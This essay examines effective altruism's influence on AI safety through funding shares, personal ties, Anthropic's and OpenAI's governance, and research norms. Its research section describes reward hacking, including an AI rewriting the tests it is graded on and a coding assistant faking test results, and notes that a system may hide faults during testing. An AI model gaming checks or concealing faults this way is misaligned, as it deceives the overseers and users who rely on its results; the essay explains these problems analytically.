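The same method can show that a single organisation relies mostly on one funder, even when its list of supporters suggests otherwise. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by AI companies. But if FAR.AI raised only a little over $30 million, the Coefficient grant of $28.7 million makes up roughly nine-tenths of the total. Another supporter is the Georgetown policy centre that Open Philanthropy helped to found.

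FAR.AI's grant is restricted, which means it pays for purposes the funder approved in advance: a larger technical team with internships and fellowships, a governance team and related costs. An unrestricted grant, usually called general support, lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so a director can start a project that the funder never considered. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years.

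The difference between restricted and unrestricted grants is smaller when an organisation has other money. If a donor pays for internships that the organisation would have run anyway, the organisation can spend the savings on something else. A funder can also refuse to renew an unrestricted grant. EA's share of unrestricted income is therefore worth calculating separately. An organisation that gets 80% of its income from EA donors, but all its unrestricted income from others, can still begin work that no EA donor likes.

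### Whether another donor would have paid

A funder's share of a project's budget doesn't show who would have paid otherwise. If ten donors were eager to support a project and Coefficient Giving happened to be first, the project depends on it much less than its share suggests. EA funding can also depend on outside funding. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Another donor's dollar can then let a grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, so a grantee that loses an outside donor may have to accept less EA money too.

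Funding accounts omit grants that a funder declined to make. Coefficient says some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. If such a group never finds another backer, the field becomes smaller and EA's share of the field's funding looks higher, even though EA has spent no more.

### Who chooses the grants

Donors often rely on other people to choose their grants. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient. In October 2025 Coefficient was also advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, so its judgement affects money that never passes through it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by Coefficient staff, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several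 years, but that very few advisers can direct it. If those donors all consult the same few people, adding donors will bring less independence than it appears to. At SFF and Lightcone Commons, by contrast, several outside evaluators recommend how to spend some of a single donor's money, Moskovitz's. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

A share of funding also doesn't show whether a funder has used its influence. Cases occasionally become public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had received an earlier grant, because it found some of his public statements objectionable. This shows that a funder can react to what a recipient says, but it is one case, and SFF is only on the broad list. Influence leaves even less evidence when organisations anticipate a funder's reaction. Jack Lewars, who advises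 major donors, recalls in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

### Independence from AI companies

The interests of AI companies, like those of EA donors, might affect the safety research they fund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off of the Long-Term Future Fund, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that nonprofits and universities need money from outside the AI companies. Its main reason is that companies have to satisfy investors in a competitive market, so they may play down serious risks, overestimate their ability to control them, or favour solutions that also help their finances, such as rules that burden competitors. Researchers the companies don't pay may find it easier to say that a company is acting irresponsibly.

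The fund adds that companies prefer research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and neglect more theoretical work. It also argues that companies pay established researchers but do little to train newcomers. The argument about incentives is the strongest, because it would still hold if companies funded every kind of research and trained thousands of people. But the fund has an interest in the conclusion, since it raises money to make such grants itself.

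Some funders have adopted rules to limit their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, so that they don't profit from companies that their policy grants might affect. The rule removes a financial interest, but Coefficient still chooses which companies to support.

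The main reply is that a nonprofit can stop depending on the companies only to depend on a single philanthropist instead. Lewars argues that Coefficient's grantees often have no other funder able to take over most of their costs, and that several large funders would be better than one very large one. He runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could gain from this, and says readers should discount his view for that reason. He also concedes that new foundations might hire people with the same opinions, and that having more funders makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project the rest would refuse.

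The reply does not show that company money is as good as any other. A philanthropist has no product whose sales would suffer if researchers found it dangerous, though they may have firm beliefs about which dangers matter. Company money is the more serious conflict when researchers are testing that company's model. But a donor who is committed to the view that AI risk deserves more attention than other problems may be just as great a concern when researchers are judging whether it does.

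It is also difficult to reduce both kinds of dependence at once. Lewars thinks only the OpenAI Foundation, the co-founders of AI companies and the trust that helps govern Anthropic could match Good Ventures' resources. All of them owe their money or their position to an AI company. If they become the alternative to Coefficient, EA's share of the field's funding will probably fall, but more of the field will rely on fortunes whose value depends on the companies it is supposed to examine. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares in AI companies before making grants and letting someone without a stake in the industry choose the recipients.

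## Telling personal ties from power over decisions

A published grant at least shows how much a donor gave, but personal ties are harder to interpret, and people often treat them as proof of control. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a memo by a political adviser to Donald Trump that circulated in the White House in September 2026. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the EA network. He also named Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. He called these ties "The Anthropic knot". The marriage and several other ties are real, but they concern personnel and founding networks. To show that EA has a part in Anthropic's governance, the adviser would need evidence that somebody could overrule the company's leaders on the movement's behalf.

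### Four kinds of personal connection

A person may identify as an effective altruist, have worked for an EA organisation, attend EA events, or be close to someone in the movement. Any of these can be true without the others.

The most direct tie to effective altruism is calling oneself an effective altruist. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, did so in a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Few people are so explicit. In TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a Chinese podcast interview from November 2026, the technology journalist Afra says many of her friends are very EA but don't consider themselves members. Others tell her they aren't EA but are close to people who are.

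Past employment leaves a public record. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. People who make such moves keep their opinions and friendships but give up their authority at the funder.

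Attendance at events is weaker evidence, because people go to conferences to recruit, look for work or argue. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, and three of them were recruiters.

Friendship and marriage can be the closest ties and the hardest to weigh. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, was once Dario's roommate, according to The Standard. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, was once married to William MacAskill. Spouses have many chances to influence each other, but knowing that two people were married doesn't show who influenced whom, or whether a past marriage still matters.

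### Counting effective altruists in the field

There are few reliable figures on how many AI safety workers identify with EA. The respondents to the 2024 survey cited earlier were effective altruists, so it can't show what share of the AI safety field they make up. As with funding, that share also depends on whether company teams and government institutes count as part of the field.

Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. A researcher might truthfully answer "no" to "Are you an effective altruist?" and "yes" to "Did EA influence your choice of career?" A survey that recruits people through EA websites will overcount effective altruists, and one that an employer runs during a political dispute over EA may undercount them. A percentage is therefore of little use without the exact question, the sampling method and the response rate.

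Two counts of behaviour can be compared with the size of Anthropic's staff. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus for its public share sale, cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The nearly 30 people who registered for the conference equal about 0.6% of that number, though the company was probably smaller at the time. More than 60 current and former employees, equal to a little over 1% of present staff, have promised a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

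These counts leave out people who agree with EA but don't sign pledges or attend conferences. Still, they don't support the idea that effective altruists make up most of Anthropic's staff. They do suggest that EA is more common there than at its competitors. Transformer found that Anthropic had more than twice as many people registered for the conference as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Those with ties include two of Anthropic's most senior people, co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who have both signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

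### Why finding one tie proves little

Suppose each person at an organisation has a 20% chance of having a past EA tie, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 10 staff has a tie is then 89% (1 − 0.8^10). With 20 staff, it is 99%. Even if each person's chance is only 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 staff has a tie is 64%.

Someone who looks for a single tie will therefore usually find one, whether or not EA has any special role in the organisation. At a 10-person organisation that EA does run, the chance of finding at least one tie is 100%, compared with 89% at the ordinary organisation. That makes the finding only 1.12 times as likely where EA is in charge, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Finding that at least five of the 10 people have ties is much more informative, because this would happen only about 3% of the time at the ordinary organisation.

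In reality people hire their friends, so ties cluster. Some organisations will have many and others none, so a high count is less surprising than you would expect from the 3% figure. But an investigator who finds a cluster has still learned that the organisation may recruit from a narrow circle.

The result also depends on how many kinds of tie an investigator looks for. If each person has a 10% chance of each of four kinds of tie, such as a past job, an event, a donation and a shared house, the chance that they have at least one is 34%. In an organisation of 10 people, the chance that at least one person has a tie is above 98%. A fair investigator would report how many people they checked, what counted as a tie and how many people had none, and would run the same search at a comparable organisation.

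### Founding networks and staff turnover

New organisations inherit connections in several ways. A spin-off takes staff, methods and often donors from the organisation it began in. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell like this, and METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders also shared a previous employer, but it was a competing AI company. All seven had worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

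Shared buildings create ties between legally separate organisations. Lighthaven, a group of six or seven houses in Berkeley, hosts talks and conferences for rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Afra estimates that Berkeley has several dozen organisations that test or audit AI systems. People who meet often will hear of vacancies and unfinished research before outsiders do. According to hearsay repeated by Afra's interviewer, anyone who says they are not an effective altruist may be kept out of many events in San Francisco.

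Training programmes and early research jobs give newcomers friends and references as well as skills. Afra describes young researchers with doctorates who find plenty of jobs and grants in AI safety, with good salaries. She says the organisations take little interest in directing their research and nobody asks them to change their beliefs, yet many come to share the field's worries by talking to its members every day. She adds that people can now pick up the same worries from the ordinary news.

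These ties weaken as staff leave, at a rate that depends on who replaces them. Suppose all of a new organisation's staff come from one network, and a fifth of the staff, chosen at random, leave each year. If every replacement comes from elsewhere, the network's share falls to 33% after five years and 11% after ten. If half the replacements come from the same network, its share is still 66% after five years and never falls below 50%.

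Growth can shrink a founding network's share of the staff faster than turnover can. Anthropic had around 300 employees in late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, so at least 94% of its September 2026 staff had joined since then. But hiring does not reduce the power of founders who keep a controlling vote.

### Why ties still deserve attention

A dense network can affect people's work even if nobody in it gives orders. Managers who hire through acquaintances get references they trust but may never meet good candidates from outside. Afra says that established think tanks in Washington struggle to find qualified AI policy analysts because able young people go to EA-funded organisations. If funders, evaluators and AI companies all recruit from the same few hundred people, researchers may also hesitate to criticise any of them for fear of offending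 a future employer.

Friends in AI safety may be reluctant to criticise each other, as friends are anywhere. This is hard to observe because withheld criticism leaves no record. Carlsmith showed his announcement to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, although he wrote that he spoke only for himself. That is normal courtesy when changing jobs, but it is also a small example of why someone with ties to two organisations might be tactful about both.

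Personal ties evidently don't prevent criticism, though. People use the field's web forums to criticize its own institutions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, questioned whether the company's main safeguard worked. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But Coxon spoke out as he left, and colleagues who stay have more to lose.

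People in the same circle may also share assumptions that none of them questions. Carlsmith recalls that his team summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". To guard against its own biases, the team tried to write reports that a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy could follow and challenge. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on sceptical outsiders having time to read long reports, and the team knew that most of its potential audience would not engage in that depth.

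### Who can appoint, remove, veto or defund

To establish whether a tie comes with power, it helps to ask who can appoint or remove the organisation's leaders, veto their decisions, or cut off their money. A spouse, friend or former employee can do none of these things unless they also hold a post or a budget that allows it. A donor with no right to appoint anyone may still be able to close an organisation by ending its grant. A single director can see confidential information and argue with the managers, but usually needs other directors' votes to overrule them.

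It also matters whether the power would work in practice. On OpenAI's board, for example, people with EA ties held formal power and used it.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. The grant was for general support, at $10 million a year for three years. In its public explanation, Open Philanthropy said that Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversee the organisation's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money, which made the board seat a main reason for the grant.

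Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties in the same document. Dario Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties alone would have given an outsider reason to suspect influence, but Karnofsky's power over decisions came from his vote on the board and his organisation's ability to withhold grant money.

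The grant and board seat gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI, but not control. Karnofsky needed other directors' support to appoint or remove OpenAI's leaders. The grant was worth about a third of OpenAI's roughly $30 million in spending in 2017, so losing it would have hurt. But OpenAI could spend the money as it chose, and the threat of losing it mattered much less after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year.

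In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Toner was among the directors who voted to remove him, and TheWrap noted that some of them had EA ties. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable shares. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal power to remove him but couldn't make the decision last against people who could take away the company's money and workers. Their EA ties don't show that anyone in EA told them to dismiss him, since directors with EA friends can also act on their own judgement.

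### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company added a trust with a special class of shares, Class T, which earn the trustees no money but let them elect and remove directors. The Trust elected one of five directors at first and was due to elect three by November 2024. It now has the right to elect a majority of a seven-person board.

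This is considerable power, because a board chooses and supervises the chief executive. But the trustees can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do so. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees must also receive notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company, which is a weaker power than a veto.

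Nine people have served as trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four in office in October 2026, with one seat vacant.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly a managing director of GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 |
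| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, then of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | 2026, until August |
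| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

TheWrap counted at least two of the first five trustees as connected to EA, Robinson and Christiano, who wrote often on EA forums. Counting careers in the kind of global health work that GiveWell supports would add Shah and Bahl. Robinson is the clearest case of a personal tie combined with power, because he took over the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was a trustee. The head of one of the movement's central organisations therefore had a vote on who would direct Anthropic. He still needed other trustees to agree, and the Trust's legal purpose is to serve Anthropic's mission, not EA.

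Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member, was also a director of Anthropic until 2024. His departure and Robinson's removed the two most direct connections between EA organisations and the company's governance.

Of the trustees still in office, the three who joined most recently came from neither EA organisations nor AI safety research. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano was the only trustee known mainly for technical alignment work. Because so many alignment experts have EA ties, Anthropic may find it hard to appoint trustees who both understand the risks in detail and look independent of the movement.

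The Trust's independence from the company is also open to question. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors but consult Anthropic on the choice, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. A month later Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but future trustees will know such a move is possible.

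### What the share prospectus adds

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The prospectus gives the founders more power than the Trust's name might suggest. Seven of them belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC votes by majority, so any four of its members can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic justified this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

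| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove most directors | The Trust | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Elect the other directors | The founders, through Founder LLC | At least four must agree |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | The Trust can act only by changing the directors |
| Choose new trustees | The existing trustees | They consult Anthropic |
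| Withdraw money | Investors and customers | Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand |

No EA organisation holds any of these powers. Withholding money would be an especially weak threat, since Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety spending for 2026 is less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June.

The power to overrule the Trust comes closest to giving effective altruists power over Anthropic's decisions. From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together do this. Employees vote on certain special matters through their own class of shares, which the company allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If effective altruists' habit of giving leads them to pledge more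 than their colleagues, they will have more votes per person, though nothing suggests that they would vote together.

Daniela Amodei has the most important combination of personal ties and formal power. She chairs the board and has one of the seven founders' votes. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some rules because the Trust can elect most of the board, and the company used the exemption to put her on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Her husband's career links her to two of EA's best-known institutions, but he now has a financial interest in Anthropic too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that her disclosed shareholding includes his share options and stock units. His loyalties could as easily lead EA organisations to go easier on Anthropic as give EA more influence over the company.

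The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House. Future control is harder to assess. Founders can name successors to cast their votes if they no longer can. The company must approve the names but keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't check the successors' ties.

### Anthropic's founders and the EA label

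Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Askell, an early employee but not a founder, has said that EA is "not a theme of the organization". But the pledges, the marriage, the shared house and the early investment in Anthropic by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried suggest ties to EA. All seven members of Founder LLC have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, although the promises are voluntary and they can withdraw them.

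People who take the statements at face value can point out that people can do all this without joining a movement. Someone can give away a tenth of their income, worry about AI and marry an effective altruist without adopting EA's whole list of causes or its way of ranking them. Afra's friends behave in much the same way, though they have no company to protect. Daniela Amodei made her remark before the Trump administration's attacks on EA began, so she can't have been responding to them.

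A more suspicious reader would reply that the EA label was already damaging in 2025, because Bankman-Fried had been in prison for fraud since 2023. Curi and Caputo report that Anthropic has been working to distance itself from EA, and a company that wants government contracts and public investors has good reason to do so. Daniela Amodei rejected the term without rejecting the beliefs behind it. It is also odd to say that EA is not a theme at Anthropic when the company sends recruiters to an EA conference.

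The two readings can both be true, since the founders may sincerely not feel like members and also be glad to say so. Their statements are good evidence of how they identify, but poor evidence of whom they know or what they believe, and no evidence of who has power. Mann embraced the label in writing and is often called a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC. He therefore has no part in the vote that Daniela Amodei, who rejects the label, helps to direct.

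Anthropic has personal ties to EA, so it is plainly not independent in that sense. Whether EA also has power over its decisions depends on whether its founders count as effective altruists. If they do, followers of EA hold the largest block of votes in the company. Even then, it would be difficult to name anyone in the movement who could give the founders instructions or penalize them for refusing, so EA's influence on Anthropic would have to come mainly through what the founders believe.

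## Judging the influence of ideas and funders on research

Beliefs can shape research without anyone giving orders, so knowing who holds the votes and the money isn't enough to tell whether EA influences what the field studies. People who discuss that influence often confuse three claims: that an idea came from EA, that it makes sense only to someone who accepts an EA premise such as longtermism, and that EA's money and habits determine which ideas researchers pursue. But an idea that began among effective altruists may now be useful to people who have never heard of them, and researchers may keep pursuing an idea from elsewhere only because an EA donor pays for the work.

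### Reward hacking and scalable oversight

Two well-known research problems make good test cases. One is reward hacking, in which an AI system meets the goal its trainers measure without doing the task they intended. For example, a system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. It is needed because companies train chatbots on human judgments. People compare a system's answers, and training adjusts the system to give more of the kind they preferred. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, explain that this becomes harder as systems improve, because raters may not fully understand what they are rating and collecting enough ratings may cost too much. Raters may also approve answers that only look right. The system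 then learns to win approval instead of being correct, which is a form of reward hacking.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. A second AI system can grade the answers against written principles. Two copies of a system can criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, which should raise points the judge would have missed. Or a person can work with many copies of a moderately capable system they trust, then train a stronger system to imitate the team's output. If each round preserves the person's intentions, repeating the process could produce a very capable system that still does what people want.

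### Where the two ideas came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces reward hacking and scalable oversight to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries about advanced AI into five technical problems. The other three were harmful side effects, safe exploration (letting a system try new actions without doing damage) and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Two of the 2016 paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy by March 2017, so the list came partly from people with EA ties.

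Roytburg and Miller also connect reward hacking to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to Nick Bostrom's question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. These resemblances are real, but they don't prove that the 2016 authors took the problems from either man. For Yudkowsky's scenarios, Roytburg and Miller cite a book he co-wrote in 2025, nine years after the list appeared. He had published similar warnings long before, but a historian would want to see which ones the 2016 authors had read.

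Earlier versions of both problems also appeared outside the movement. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords includes Goodhart's law, named after a British economist who wrote in the 1970s. In its usual form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking is much the same problem, with a machine pursuing the target instead of people.

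The underlying worries are decades older than EA, but people close to EA helped turn them into a research programme for modern AI. Whether the two problems "came from EA" depends on whether the speaker means the worries or the research programme.

### Whether they still need longtermism

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reasons to study reward hacking, because a coding assistant that fakes its test results is useless to its customers now. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how safety research treats race, cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers had used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, although hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. As in reward hacking, the measured goal differed from the intended one, though the algorithm didn't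 find a trick as a reward-hacking system does.

Companies also have commercial reasons to work on scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues point out that training with human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. Companies have less commercial reason to work on more ambitious methods such as debate between AI systems, which was not developed enough in 2024 to improve any product. Someone indifferent to the distant future might therefore work on checking the medical summaries AI systems write today and leave the supervision of superintelligent systems to others.

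Longtermism can affect how much priority a problem deserves, even if the problem is real regardless of one's views. Effective altruists usually set priorities by expected value, multiplying the size of each possible benefit by its probability. Suppose two projects cost the same. One will certainly save 10,000 lives this decade, and the other reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the second project saves 8,000 of them on average, and someone who counts only present people should choose the first. Someone who also counts a trillion future people will value the second project at about a million lives and choose it.

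But if the second project reduces the risk by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 present lives on average, eight times as many as the first, and longtermism makes no difference to the choice. A high estimate of the risk can therefore lead to the same research agenda as a belief in longtermism. Silva and Oduro quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as an example of misplaced priorities. He considers the possibility that machines will replace people as the dominant intelligence more serious than bias and discrimination, and he can believe this without any view about people who will live in a thousand years.

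Research on reward hacking and scalable oversight can therefore be justified without longtermism. How much work each deserves depends much less on longtermism than on probabilities that nobody can measure well, and a community's shared habits of judgement could have the most effect on how its members estimate those probabilities.

### How the community's norms work

Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, the rationalist forum, or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in AI. Forum readers also reply quickly and in detail. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside the universities why they didn't publish in ordinary venues. They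 told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or that they were too busy.

The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work or suggest other questions. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep reinventing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

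Reputation replaces some of the missing checks. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, admitted to Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. Relying on trust saves time but favours people who already share the group's interests.

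Forecasting is another shared habit. Researchers put probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI, which makes them state their beliefs precisely and lets others score them once the date has passed. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way. Some people within EA complain that their colleagues put invented numbers into a simple model and treat the result as research. A bad model can give a guess more authority than it deserves, though defenders usually argue that a bad model is better than none.

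These norms haven't made everyone agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. When McLean asked what mistakes the community had made, common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. He chose people partly for their range of opinions, so the interviews can't show how common dissent is. He also failed to interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff several interviewees criticised.

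### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is the most direct attempt to describe how these habits fit together. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors treat the field as a culture, much as an ethnographer would, and ask how its social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online community-building (which includes careers advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

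Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that the activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She takes a job building language models at a tech company and spends her free time reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has shaped what she reads, what motivates her and which career she chose. They argue that people like her carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations, and that this keeps the ideas influential in public debate.

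This is good evidence that people can enter the field through a path on which EA's ideas are hard to avoid, but weaker evidence that EA's norms determine what they later study. The student is hypothetical, although Ahmed and her co-authors say her path resembles a real one. They also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so readers can't tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety. Physicists, for example, also share unreviewed papers and hire people they know. The study dates from around 2023, shortly after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, and most of the field's money and many of its staff have arrived since.

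### A proposed code for safety research

Rules for checking safety claims could make up for some of these weaknesses. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the field needs stricter rules than other AI research because it has to prove a different kind of claim. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something well on average, while safety researchers have to show that it won't do something, even rarely or when provoked. A system that behaves properly 99.9% of the time may still fail in the one case that matters, and it may hide its faults during testing.

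Navaie's code has eight principles. Researchers should share their materials openly, report failures and conflicts of interest, match claims to evidence, have outsiders verify major results, preserve data and models, invite others to attack their work, list what remains uncertain, and explain which decisions the results can support. The demands increase with the stakes, so someone exploring a new idea mainly has to label guesses and disclose conflicts, but a company that relies on a result to release a model should follow the whole code.

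To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discussed limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Met the standard for openness | 1 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

The last result is striking, but it comes from only ten papers. Navaie's own 95% confidence interval includes true rates of independent verification as high as about 28%. Nobody else coded the papers, so his judgement is unchecked. In a separate trial, scorers who applied the eight principles to eight papers largely agreed with each other. That makes the principles usable, but it doesn't prove that following them improves research.

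Independent verification would make the field rely less on reputation, since readers could trust a result without knowing who produced it. But the code mostly governs how researchers support their answers, so a field could follow all eight principles and still study only the problems that one donor cares about. The rule on disclosing funding is the most relevant to EA's influence, because it would let others compare the topics that different funders support. Navaie also accepts that AI failures could harm a whole civilisation, which many critics dispute, so the code doesn't test that assumption.

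### The gap between safety and ethics research

If a shared outlook restricts the choice of questions, one might expect safety researchers to keep apart from AI ethics researchers, who focus on present-day harms. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this separation. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

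In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, either safety or ethics. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would explain, though the difference between those two percentages is modest.

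Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from having a few very prolific authors in the network. Their finding that 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects also fits poorly with the picture of two closed camps, though one keyword from the other list was enough to put an author in that category.

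The sample leaves out journals, preprints and forum posts, and much of the work with the closest ties to EA appears in preprints and forum posts. Roytburg and Miller consider EA a heavy influence on safety research, but they didn't record who funded any of the papers. Differences in training and method could have produced the same gap without any influence from donors.

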